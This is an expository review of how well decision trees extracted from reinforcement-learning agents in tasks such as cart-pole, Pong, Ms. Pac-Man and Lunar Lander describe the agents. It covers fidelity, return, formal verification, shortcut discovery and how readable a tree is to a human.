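The printed trees also omit some tests, because Qian and colleagues cut them to a depth of three to make them legible but evaluated the full trees. Below the printed leaf, the full tree may have further tests that lead to a different engine for some of the states, so the three tests may not be a sufficient reason for the full tree's choice.

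### Which action, why, and what would change it

The tests along a branch fully determine which action the tree takes. How well they predict the network's action depends on how often the tree and the network agree in that part of the state space.

"Why this action?" can mean several things. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour (its choice of action), of outcomes (what follows from its actions, such as the reward) and of predictions (the agent's estimates of those outcomes). They argue that earlier work often confused the three. A tree fitted to action labels can only explain behaviour. Its branches don't contain explanations in terms of outcomes, such as "because the pole would otherwise fall within three steps".

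Even for behaviour, a branch doesn't show whether a test counted for or against the action. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that variable's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the variables could become known. The earlier example policy pushes right if either variable is positive. If states are spread evenly over the four combinations of signs, the chance of a push to the right is 75% before anything is known. Learning that the angle is not positive lowers it to 50%, and then learning that the angular velocity is positive raises it to 100%. In the other order, learning the angular velocity raises the chance from 75% to 100%, and learning the angle changes nothing. On average, the angular velocity adds 37.5 percentage points and the angle subtracts 12.5. The angle not being positive was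 therefore evidence against pushing right, even though the branch lists it as a condition for that action.

Sometimes nothing in the state explains the action. ReShap's Ms. Pac-Man network trained with A2C took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Its tree is a single leaf with no tests, which describes the recorded behaviour perfectly. Explaining why the network does this requires looking at how it was trained.

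Finding out what would change the action requires looking at other branches. Reversing a test may not change the action. For example, the angle test is redundant when the angular velocity is positive, because the policy pushes right whether the angle is positive or not. Izza and colleagues define a *contrastive explanation* as a minimal set of variables that could change the outcome if they took other values. To find the contrastive explanations for a state, a program goes through every leaf with a different action, notes which variables would have to change to reach it, and discards any set that contains a smaller one. This is fast because there can't be more contrastive explanations than leaves.

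Two leaves of the three-test tree push left. From Gymnasium's sample state, reaching one requires a change in both the angle and the angular velocity, while reaching the other requires only that the angle fall from 0.023 to −0.02 or below. The method minimises the set of variables that change, so its contrastive explanation is the angle alone. But the change in both variables is much smaller, since the tree would push left if the angle fell by 0.003 and the angular velocity by 0.015. Somebody who wants to know how close the agent is to switching needs the size of the change. Both answers come from the tree, so an engineer who cares about the network should run it on the altered states to check that it also pushes left.

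## Does the tree tell the truth about the network?

The usual measure of how well a tree describes a network is its fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action. Qian and colleagues write it as

fidelity = (1/|S|) Σ 1[tree(s) = network(s)]

Here S is a set of test states, |S| is the number of states in it, and the term in brackets is 1 when the actions match and 0 when they differ. A fidelity of 0.95 means that the tree correctly predicts the network's action in 95% of the test states. The formula does not specify which states belong in S, and the same tree can score very differently on different sets.

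### Which states count

Suppose a cart-pole network acts differently when the cart is more than 2 units from the centre, because the end of the track is near. This outer zone makes up about 17% of the track. A tree that ignores the cart's position disagrees with the network in half of the states in this zone and nowhere else. The network spends 1% of its steps in the zone. When the tree is in control, it spends 10% of its steps there because it lets the cart drift.

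| Test states | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| States the network visits | 99.5% |
| States the tree visits | 95% |
| States spread evenly along the track | 91.7% |

Qian and colleagues average over states that the network visits. This suits predicting the network's normal behavior, because each situation counts as often as it comes up. If the tree will take control, the states that the tree visits matter more. Sampling states evenly covers unusual situations best, but in a task with many variables, most of those states could never occur, and the network's actions in them may be meaningless.

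A high score on visited states is weak evidence that the tree is right in unusual ones. In the example, the tree could be wrong in every state near the end of the track and still have a fidelity of 99%. An engineer would probably want the explanation most in those states, when the cart is about to run off.

If a tree matches the network in all of *n* independently drawn states, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 states this is 0.3%, or one to two steps in a 500-step episode. The real uncertainty is larger because successive states in an episode are nearly alike, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The test states should also exclude those used to fit the tree, since a tree with no size limit can match the network in almost all of them.

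A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If a game agent stands still in 90% of states, a single-leaf tree that always predicts standing still has a fidelity of 90%. A tree that scores 95% on the same agent still disagrees with it half as often as the single-leaf tree does.

### Errors in critical states

Fidelity counts all disagreements equally. In a sample of 1,000 cart-pole states, the pole might be nearly upright in 990 and about to fall in 10. A tree that disagrees with the network only in those 10 has a fidelity of 99%, but it may drop the pole in every episode.

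VIPER's weights, which measure how much a wrong action could cost in each state, give a very different score. With the earlier invented values of 0.2 for an upright pole and 92 for a falling one,

weighted fidelity = (990 × 0.2) / (990 × 0.2 + 10 × 92) = 18%

The tree predicts the network's push 99% of the time, but the states it gets right contain only 18% of what was at stake. Reporting fidelity separately for the dangerous states shows this more simply: the tree matches the network in 0 out of 10. This requires no Q-values, only a rule for identifying those states, such as a pole angle above 8 degrees.

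In the corridor example, an extreme case, a policy agreed with its teacher in 90% of states and earned no reward. The example was artificial, but something similar happens in trained agents.

### Fidelity and return in ReShap

In ReShap, Qian and colleagues fitted three kinds of simple model to recorded play: decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. They did this for two Atari games and Lunar Lander. One of the Atari games is RoadRunner, in which a bird flees from a coyote. The table shows each model's return as a percentage of the network's:

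| Task | Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

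Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds the result, as if action 7 lay halfway between actions 6 and 8, although the numbering is arbitrary. This works especially poorly in RoadRunner because the game has 18 actions.

The table leaves out the A2C networks for the two Atari games. The RoadRunner network took action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states, and the Ms. Pac-Man network always took action 8. Any model that always outputs the network's single action has a fidelity of 100% and earns the network's full return, so these cases don't test how well a tree can imitate a network.

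For the DQN network in Lunar Lander, the tree agreed with the network more often than logistic regression did (78.0% of states against 73.0%) but earned less than a quarter as much reward. The tree's disagreements must have been more harmful on average, or logistic regression's were improvements, and probably both are true.

The 198.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because the DQN network probably scored far below 200, the mark for a successful landing, and a low score is easier to double. If the network had scored 200, linear regression's −1,471% would be a score of −2,942, but the trees that crashed in the comparison by Marton and colleagues scored only between −150 and −200. Percentages of return are hard to interpret in any task where scores can be close to zero or negative, so the network's actual score should appear next to them.

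The returns and fidelities are also for the full trees, whereas the printed trees stop at a depth of three. Readers therefore can't assume that the printed tree for the DQN network matches the network in 78.0% of states. They can estimate how good a printed tree is from its leaves, which show how many training states reach each leaf and what share of those states have the most common action. The average of these shares, weighted by the number of states, is the printed tree's fidelity on its training data.

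An earlier version of the method had even larger gaps between fidelity and return. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted their models to a small number of states estimated to lie on the boundaries between actions, 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, the tree agreed with the DQN network in only 54.7% of states but still earned a higher return. In Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression agreed with the PPO network in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. ReShap uses all the recorded states and gets different results for the same games, so the older figures are mainly useful as a warning against judging return by fidelity or fidelity by return.

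### When the tree does better than its teacher

A tree that clearly earns more than its network must act differently somewhere, which may make it a better policy but a worse description.

Trees often score higher than the networks they were extracted from. In the 2024 paper on editable tree policies, Kohler and colleagues extracted trees of only 16 nodes that did so on classic control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Part of such a gain can arise without making the tree a less accurate description of the network. A PPO network may choose its actions partly at random, and a tree that always takes the network's most likely action can score higher by leaving out the random moves. The rest of the gain comes from choosing actions the network doesn't favor, which can hide the network's faults from a reader.

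A tree that matches the network's return may still describe the network poorly, since different actions can earn the same score. A more demanding test is to start both from the same states and compare which episodes each fails, and how.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This is right for a model that will replace the network, but they present their models as interpretations of the network, and for that purpose fidelity should be the main measure. Their Lunar Lander result is a reason to distrust fidelity as a predictor of return, but it doesn't support preferring return as a measure of how well a model describes a network.

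### A proof about the tree

The strongest result for any extracted tree is Bastani and colleagues' proof for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. It shows what a tree can make possible, but also how little can be learned about the network from it.

Five numbers describe a state of the game: the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) and the position of the paddle at the bottom of the screen. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that the tree never loses, however long the game goes on. They reduced this to a claim about a limited number of steps:

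*If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it is back in the upper half within 40 steps.*

Forty steps are enough for the slowest ball to travel the height of the screen twice. If the claim is true, it applies again each time the ball comes back, so the ball never gets past the paddle.

A tree makes this claim easy to check by computer. Within each leaf's box of states, the tree takes a single action and the ball and paddle move according to a simple linear formula, so the claim becomes a long combination of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues gave its negation to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such combinations. Any values it finds describe a game that the tree loses. If no such values exist, the claim is proved.

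Z3 found the losing game described earlier, in which the paddle swings back and forth and misses the ball. Ordinary testing had missed this fault, since the 31-node tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. As an alternative to adding a test at the top of the tree, Bastani and colleagues tried making the paddle one unit longer, which changes the game instead of the policy. They ran Z3 again after each repair, and it proved that no losing games remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

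The network did not lose this game, so the fault was introduced during extraction. An engineer who treated the tree as a description of the network would have blamed the network for a mistake it doesn't make. The proof also covers only the repaired tree, which it shows is safe. Bastani and colleagues say that they have no way of knowing whether the network loses from some other starting position.

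A proof about a tree would apply to the network only if the two were certain to take the same action in every state that can arise. A fidelity of 99.9% isn't enough, because the remaining 0.1% could include the losing move. Proving complete agreement would mean analysing the network itself, which the tree was meant to make unnecessary.

Another of their experiments shows how hard that work is. For the tree that plays Atari Pong, they computed how far a state could change before the tree's action changed. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states, even though the tree has 769 nodes. They then trained a network on the same input variables and ran the same test on it with Reluplex, then a leading program for verifying networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

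None of this is a drawback when the tree replaces the network. The network no longer chooses actions, so its safety doesn't matter, and the proof covers the policy in use.

### The Pong agents that followed the opponent

Extracted trees have also revealed faults in agents. In the clearest case, a tree that Delfosse and colleagues extracted from a Pong agent showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Their agents, SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), choose actions based on the objects on the screen and the relations between them, so a person can read each test in the tree as a statement about the game.

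Nobody seems to have known before this that the opponent's paddle reveals the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that an agent may rely more on the paddle than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, making the paddle a more reliable signal.

Hiding the opponent reduced both the tree agents and ordinary networks trained on the screen image to random play. But the tree's teacher was a different network, a small one that took the relations between objects as input. The evidence therefore shows that many Pong agents share a weakness, but not that the tree described its own teacher correctly in every respect.

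The agents they then trained without the opponent in the inputs scored an average of 17.5 out of a possible 21, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent. The new agents did this by returning steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. An agent evidently doesn't need to see the opponent to win, so the dependence was a shortcut.

### Testing the networks themselves

In a larger follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested networks directly. They argue that only changing the game exposes a shortcut explicitly, and that importance maps are insufficient because in Pong they made the networks appear to play sensibly.

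They changed the games by overwriting values in their memory. To keep the opponent in Pong stationary, for example, their program resets the opponent's height to its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

A lower score in a changed game does not prove that the network used a shortcut, because the changed game might be harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that make games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. To check that the changed games were easier, they had about 130 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both versions. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

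The networks mostly got worse. Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from each result and calculated

change = (score in new version − score in original) / |score in original|

so that −100% means a network does no better than random play. Even IMPALA, the method whose networks held up best, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The tree-based SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20%, but they too lost at least 30% in six of the 15 games. Working with objects protected them from changes of colour, and much less from changes in how the game works.

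These results make it likely that shortcuts are widespread, but they are weaker evidence about any particular network. A network that does follow the ball might still fail when the opponent freezes, simply because the screen is unfamiliar. A fall in score also doesn't show which shortcut a network was using. An extracted tree is useful here because it suggests a specific variable to change, and researchers can then test whether the network relies on that variable.

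### Editing the tree

Kohler and colleagues changed the Pong policy instead of the game. Their method, INTERPRETER, extracts a tree and converts it into a short Python program of if-else statements, which a person can edit. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's height. They replaced that height with the ball's and changed nothing else.

The edited program played the original game as well as before. When the opponent was stationary, it kept its score, while the unedited program's score dropped. The two programs faced the same unfamiliar screens and differed in only one variable, so that variable must explain the difference. This is better evidence of a cause than the drop in score alone. Delfosse and colleagues had needed to train a new agent to get the same improvement.

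But the edit repairs only the program. Anyone who still uses the network will have to retrain it, perhaps with the opponent hidden. The edited program also no longer describes the network in the states that the edit affects. Editing is therefore a benefit of trees that replace networks.

The same is true of their edit in Seaquest, a submarine game. According to the manual, the player should rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent for destroying enemies and gives it nothing for each diver it brings to the surface. Both the network and the 32-node program extracted from it collected divers but failed to bring them up. Kohler and colleagues added a line at the top of the program that tests a diver's position to send the submarine upwards. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

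In this case the fault was in the network, and the tree had copied it faithfully. Anybody could have found it by watching the network play. Delfosse and colleagues describe a similar fault in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and both the networks and the trees learned to do this and did not finish the level. The trees make the habit easier to see, but its cause is in the rewards, which do not appear in a tree. Delfosse and colleagues solved the problem by adding a reward for moving towards the child, after which the agents completed the level every time.

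Some edits have nothing to do with faults in the network. In Tennis, no INTERPRETER program of up to 64 nodes could match the network. Kohler and colleagues extracted two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and wrote a test that chooses between them based on the player's position. The combination scored higher than a single 64-node program. The test at the top improved the policy, but it came from a person's knowledge of the game, not from the network.

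### Full agreement with a known rule

We usually can't look up a neural network's true reason for an action and compare it with the tree. Kohler and colleagues also used INTERPRETER on a policy whose reasons were known, a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. As they describe it, the schedule applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting.

The extracted program gave the same amounts as the expert, a fidelity of 100%. But although the schedule needs only the date, the program's tests compare the nitrogen level with the number of days since planting, the weight of the grain, the growth stage and the biomass of the plants. Plants get heavier as the season goes on, so their weight can stand in for the date, just as the opponent's paddle stood in for the ball.

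An agricultural expert reviewed the variables the program relied on and found them consistent with agronomic principles. Maize needs different amounts of nitrogen at different stages of growth, which may well be why the expert chose those dates. But the policy follows a fixed schedule and doesn't measure growth. If a disease stunted the plants, the policy would still call for fertiliser on day 80. The program might not, because its tests on biomass and grain weight could come out differently.

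## How deep can a tree be before people cannot follow it?

A deeper tree can usually match a network more closely, but it gives people more to read. A reader answers at most one test per level to follow a single decision, but has to take in every branch to understand the whole policy. The number of branches can double with each level.

### The arithmetic

In a *full* tree every branch has the same number of tests. At depth *d* it has 2^*d* leaves and 2^(*d*+1) − 1 nodes.

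| Depth | Leaves | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 127 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 65,535 |

Going from depth 3 to depth 10 roughly triples the work of following one branch and multiplies the number of leaves by 128.

Extracted trees are rarely full. Kohler and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on editable tree programs that a tree with *K* leaves always has 2*K* − 1 nodes but can be as deep as *K* − 1. Its depth must be at least log₂ *K*, rounded up. VIPER's perfect Pong tree has 769 nodes and therefore 385 leaves. Eight levels allow only 256 leaves, so the tree has a depth of at least 9. Bastani and colleagues grew no tree deeper than 16, so the Pong tree's longest branch has between 9 and 16 tests. At five seconds per test, a person could follow that branch in 80 seconds or less. Reading all 384 splits once would take 32 minutes, and the reader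 would still have to work out how they fit together.

Depth can also make a tree look harder than it is. Suppose a tree is a chain of ten tests, and at each test half of the remaining states go straight to a leaf. The chain has a depth of 10 but only 11 leaves, and the average state passes through two tests:

average tests = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 2

A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and needs ten tests for every state. In an uneven tree, the average number of tests per state depends on which states the agent visits, so a low average can hide long branches for rare situations. An engineer who wants to know how the agent rescues a falling pole may need to follow the one branch with ten tests.

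People also have to consult a policy more often than an ordinary classifier. A doctor may use a diagnostic tree once per patient, but an agent chooses an action at every step. In their 2025 comparison of about 40,000 extracted policies, Kohler and colleagues suggest that a human operator might read a policy many times before an episode ends. Following a 500-step cart-pole episode by hand would take 1,000 comparisons with a full tree of depth 2 and 5,000 with one of depth 10. In practice, people will check only a few steps, which may not be typical.

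### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that simulatability can mean how easily a person can reproduce the calculation behind a single action or how easily they can read through the entire model. A large tree can be easy to use for one action but far too long to read in full. Lipton concluded that a compact network can be easier to grasp as a whole than a very deep tree.

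A cart-pole network with two layers of two units each and one output for each push has 22 adjustable numbers. Working out one push by hand takes 16 multiplications and some additions. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 thresholds, but working out one push takes only ten comparisons. The tree is much easier to use for a single state, but the network is short enough to write on two lines.

Someone could read all 22 numbers in the network and still not know when it pushes left, because the effect of each number depends on the others. Each leaf of the tree, however, can be read as a condition and an action. Lipton's comparison is a good argument against calling every tree readable, but it doesn't show that small networks are readable.

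Xiong and colleagues say that a person can simulate a tree if its depth or number of leaves is limited, because the person can follow the path by hand. They also call trees *decomposable*, meaning that each test is an understandable rule by itself. They don't say how low the limit has to be. A patient reader could follow even the longest branch of the 769-node Pong tree by hand, so this standard is easy to meet. A test is understandable only if the reader knows what its variable means, which isn't true of "F13 ≤ 0.81" in the Ms. Pac-Man trees.

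### Measuring readability without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on measures a computer can calculate. Many count nodes, while *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts leaves. Kohler and colleagues object that counting nodes is not enough, because a person reads only a few of them to find one action.

Running time is another possible measure of how hard a policy is to follow, since a policy that takes fewer operations should take a person fewer steps. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues timed their trees in two forms. A tree took 236 microseconds per action in scikit-learn and 79 as a plain Python program, while the neural networks took 466. The programs were converted from the same trees, so most of the threefold difference between the two forms must be due to software and has little to do with how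 hard the policy is to follow.

In the 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues try to remove this problem by *unfolding* every policy, which means rewriting it as a plain Python program with all its arithmetic spelled out. They run each program's operations one at a time on the same type of processor. A typical program for a trained model gets an action through a single line that calls the model, and unfolding replaces that line with the full calculation.

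They then use the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

The policies came from 15 kinds of model: linear formulas, ordinary trees in five sizes, *oblique* trees (whose splits can test a combination of variables) in the same five sizes, and small networks in four sizes. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

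Before unfolding, policies of the same kind scored almost the same whatever their size, so a tree of 128 nodes looked about as readable as a tree of 4. Kohler and colleagues rejected these scores because people in earlier user studies had judged models of different sizes differently. After unfolding, the scores varied with size. Trees chose actions faster than networks, which suggests that a single decision is easier to follow in a tree. But a network's program could be shorter than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters, which agrees with Lipton's argument.

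Kohler and colleagues also asked whether a readable policy has to earn less reward. For each task, they ran the highest-scoring policy of each kind for another 100 episodes. A tree offered the best combination of reward and readability in Pong, while a small network did in Lunar Lander. Both results held whether readability was measured by running time or by program size. The Lunar Lander result is consistent with the comparison by Marton and colleagues, in which extracted trees of depth 5 and depth 8 both crashed, so a tree for that task may be both hard to read and bad at landing.

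In some tasks none of the small policies was good enough. The version of Pong in this comparison describes a state with 20 numbers, and some fairly readable policies solved it. Seaquest uses 180 numbers, and none of the 15 kinds of model reached the score that counted as solving it. When Kohler and colleagues tried to predict readability from the properties of a task, the number of state variables was the most useful predictor. It accounted for 81% of the total importance when they predicted running time and 36% when they predicted program size. Some of this is automatic, because every extra variable adds a term to a linear formula or a network, whereas a tree can leave a variable out.

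### What running time and program size miss

A computer and a person find different things difficult. One of the unfolded programs is a linear policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It calculates a score for each of three actions from the car's position *x* and velocity *v*, and takes the action with the highest score:

```
push left    0.969 x  − 30.830 v + 0.575
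do nothing  −0.205 x  + 22.592 v − 0.63
push right  −0.763 x  +  8.237 v + 0.054
```

At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. A tree with the single test "is the car moving right?" could give the same answer. A processor does either calculation almost instantly. Most people would need a calculator and about a minute for the six multiplications, but could do the tree's test at a glance. Running time can correctly rank the tree as easier to follow, but it probably understates how much easier it is for people.

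Measuring readability by program size penalizes descriptive variable names. In Python, the pole's angular velocity might appear as `s[3]`, which is 4 characters long, or as `pole_angular_velocity`, which is 21. Readers would prefer the full name, but it makes the program larger and so worsens its score. Neither measure accounts for what the variables mean. A tree that tests the pole's angle would get the same score as a tree of the same shape that tests F13, if their variable names were equally long.

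Kohler and colleagues check their measures against earlier user studies and find that the broad conclusions agree: trees are easier to follow than formulas, and size matters. This is reasonable support for using the measures to rank policies, but not for setting a limit, because no experiment has established how many microseconds or bytes are too many for a person to follow. The pruning paper acknowledges the same gap in its own work. It calls for user studies to find out which measures correlate with human understanding, and allows that the right one may be a measure it didn't try.

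### Experiments with people

The best evidence about people reading trees comes from classifiers. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared people's accuracy, speed and confidence when they solved problems with decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules. Decision tables did best on all three measures. A table and a tree can express the same policy, so some of the difficulty must come from the way a tree is drawn. A depth limit for tree diagrams may therefore not apply to the same policy in another format.

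Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing depth in *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* They put 98 questions to 69 people, using trees that differed in depth, number of leaves, number of outcomes per test and layout. The most important factor was *question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer. A deep tree can be easy if the question concerns a leaf near the root. The study ranks the sources of difficulty, but it doesn't give a depth at which people start to fail.

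Question depth is useful for policies too. To answer "What will the agent do in this state?", a reader follows one branch. To answer "Does the agent ever push right while the pole leans clearly to the left?", the reader has to check every leaf that pushes right, and the deepest of them sets the question depth. The regulator in the first section needed the answer to the second question. So a tree may be shallow enough for an operator who checks single actions but too deep for someone who has to approve the policy.

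The 15 participants in Silva and colleagues' cart-pole study, described in the first section, rated the policy tree and the decision list significantly higher than the simplified network for interpretability and usability. The type of aid had a clear effect overall (F(2, 28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001).

The tree and the list were also significantly faster to use. Silva and colleagues compared the times with Friedman's test, which ranks the three aids for each person and checks whether the rankings agree. With 15 people and three aids, the statistic would be 30 if the order were the same for everyone. It was 26, so the rankings were close to full agreement.

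Silva and colleagues compared the tree with a network whose weights they had simplified. They had also removed its activation functions, the steps that let a network represent more than a weighted sum, which left a linear formula in the shape of a network. The study therefore shows that people prefer a tree to such a formula, and the full network would surely have done worse. They analysed ratings and times but not the number of correct predictions, so people could have been quicker with the tree without being more accurate.

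The study also doesn't show how depth affects people's ability to follow a tree. Each participant saw one tree, for a task with four variables whose names have an obvious meaning. Silva and colleagues trained trees with 2 to 32 leaves, but only to measure the trees' performance. Showing participants the whole range would have begun to answer the question.

### Which tree did ReShap's participants read?

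In a larger and more recent study, reported in the ReShap paper, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each. They recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The paper says that the questions are based on its tree for the PPO network. That tree starts by testing F13 against 0.81, and the branch described earlier goes on to test F7 and F11. But the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12:

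| Question | Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Feature 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,909.615 | 2,007.798 | 15,111.683 |
| 2 | 6,187.522 | 765.015 | 6,892.513 |
| 3 | 4,254.228 | 1,093.875 | 24,553.357 |
| 4 | 8,804.404 | 0.000 | 21,856.025 |

A participant with the published tree could not have got past the root, because no question gives a value for F13. Question 4 lists a zero explicitly, which suggests that the questions give every value a participant needs and that missing values were not meant to be read as zero. The scale is also wrong, since the largest of the three feature values in the paper's worked example for this tree is 11.71, far below the thousands.

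The questions do fit the tree in the earlier version of the method, published by Qian and Zhao. Its root compares feature 12 with 14,173.283. For states at or below that value, the tree then compares feature 4 with 2,304.729 and feature 2 with 6,694.608. Question 2 passes all three tests and ends at action 7. The other three questions have feature 12 values above the root's threshold, so they take the other branch.

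So the 50 people almost certainly read the older tree. Qian and Zhao had used the same task with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and the later paper seems to have reused the questions. The later paper also still justifies choosing a tree by saying that it outperforms the PPO network, although the two perform almost equally in its new results.

The mix-up matters because the two trees are very different. Qian and Zhao fitted the old tree to only 36 states, while Qian and colleagues fitted the new one to every recorded state. The return and fidelity in the ReShap paper are for the new tree, but the human results are for the old one, and nobody has shown that people can follow the tree that performs well.

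Even for the old tree, the study gives little information about depth. Each question involves only three variables, and the one branch that can be checked has three tests. The 36 states were labelled with only four different actions, so someone guessing among those four would get one question right on average. The study charts answers, times and ratings but doesn't compare them statistically. Participants had no other model to try, so even perfect scores wouldn't show that the tree was easier to follow than a formula. Qian and colleagues list the single game and single model as a limitation.

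### Why tracing a branch is not understanding

To answer the four Ms. Pac-Man questions, participants compare three unnamed numbers with three thresholds and read off the number of an action. They could get all four right without knowing that the game has ghosts. The questions test whether people can read the diagram, which is worth knowing, but a participant who succeeds may have learned nothing about how the agent plays.

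Named variables help, but they aren't enough. Someone could correctly trace every state through the Pong tree that Delfosse and colleagues extracted and never notice that it barely uses the ball. To notice, the reader has to think about the tests the tree doesn't contain, which requires some grasp of the whole tree.

The ReShap study also scores answers by whether they agree with the tree, which is the right standard only if the tree replaces the network. If the tree instead describes the network, a reader can follow the branch perfectly and still predict the network's action wrongly, because the tree may not match the network.

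The two errors pull in opposite directions. A deeper tree can agree with the network more often, but it gives the reader more chances to slip. Consider the diagonal teacher from the section on boundaries, whose staircase trees become more accurate as they get deeper. Suppose a reader makes a mistake on 1% of tests, and any mistake leads to the wrong action. The chance of predicting the teacher correctly is then

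0.99^*d* × fidelity

| Depth | Fidelity | Reader traces correctly | Reader predicts the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| 4 | 95% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| 6 | 99% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

The tree of depth 9 has the highest fidelity, but this reader does slightly better with depth 6. The error rate is invented, and the calculation underestimates how well readers do with deep trees, because a wrong turn often leads to a leaf with the same action. A more careful reader would do best with a deeper tree. Still, the example shows that fidelity alone is a poor guide to how useful a description will be, and that the best depth depends on the reader as well as the network.

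Trust ratings don't show whether people can follow a tree. A participant who has traced four branches may give the tree a high rating simply because it looks tidy. High trust is useful only if people trust a tree less when it is wrong, and an experiment can test this only if it includes some wrong trees.

Researchers could ask people better questions, such as what the agent will do in a new state once the tree is taken away, or what change would make it switch actions. They could also plant a fault in the policy and see who finds it. If the tree describes a network, they could score people's predictions against the network's actions.

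### Is there a numerical limit?

Researchers choose size limits mostly by judgment. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 splits. Milani and colleagues stopped at depth 6, which allows 64 leaves. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to depth 3. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a paper about a program that computes policies from exact models, describes a tree with 15 layers as "not particularly helpful".

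The Storm paper gives a small tree for its task, which is deciding which fruit to pick. The tree uses a different kind of test, which checks whether more of one fruit remains than of any other. Each test combines several comparisons into one familiar idea. Three such tests could be easier to follow than two thresholds on unnamed features, so a depth limit stated only in levels would not carry over from one tree to another.

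This evidence doesn't support a specific depth limit, because no study described here gave people the same policy as trees of several depths and measured when they stopped understanding it. Most people could probably memorize a tree of depth 2 or 3 if its variables had familiar names, and nobody is likely to keep 385 leaves in mind. Between those extremes, a claim that a tree is interpretable because it has depth 6, 8 or 10 is a guess.

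Until someone runs that experiment, papers could at least report the number of leaves, the length of the longest branch and the average number of tests the tree applies in the states the agent visits. With these figures for the 769-node Pong tree, an operator would know how long it takes to check one move, and a regulator would know not to expect to read the whole policy.

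## Can a tree be made smaller without acting worse?

An extracted tree can often be made smaller without acting worse, because many of its splits reproduce choices that make little or no difference to the return. Removing these splits matters less if the tree is meant to replace the network than if it is meant to describe it.

### Where the extra splits come from

A tree with a single test can act perfectly in the four-cell grid world from the section on boundaries. At the goal, every action is equally good. In their 2026 paper on training trees by reinforcement learning, Kohler and colleagues trained a teacher for this grid with Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience. When they broke ties by taking the first action on the list, the teacher usually went left at the goal. It then used three different actions, so a tree with one test, which has only two leaves, could not copy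 it. When they broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best one-test tree.

Larger tasks leave more room for such details. Topin and colleagues tested VIPER on a production task in which an agent must make some items before it can make others. With seven kinds of item, VIPER's trees achieved the best possible return with an average depth of about 6. Trees trained directly on the reward, with a small penalty for each test, achieved the same return with a depth of 3.9. The difference in size grew with the number of items.

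Greedy growth adds unnecessary splits, as when a chance split at the root turned a three-split policy into a five-split tree. But greedy growth is hard to avoid. Kinská and colleagues note that constructing a smallest tree for a given policy is NP-complete, and Xiong and colleagues describe the search for the best tree policy as generally NP-hard. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every such problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size.

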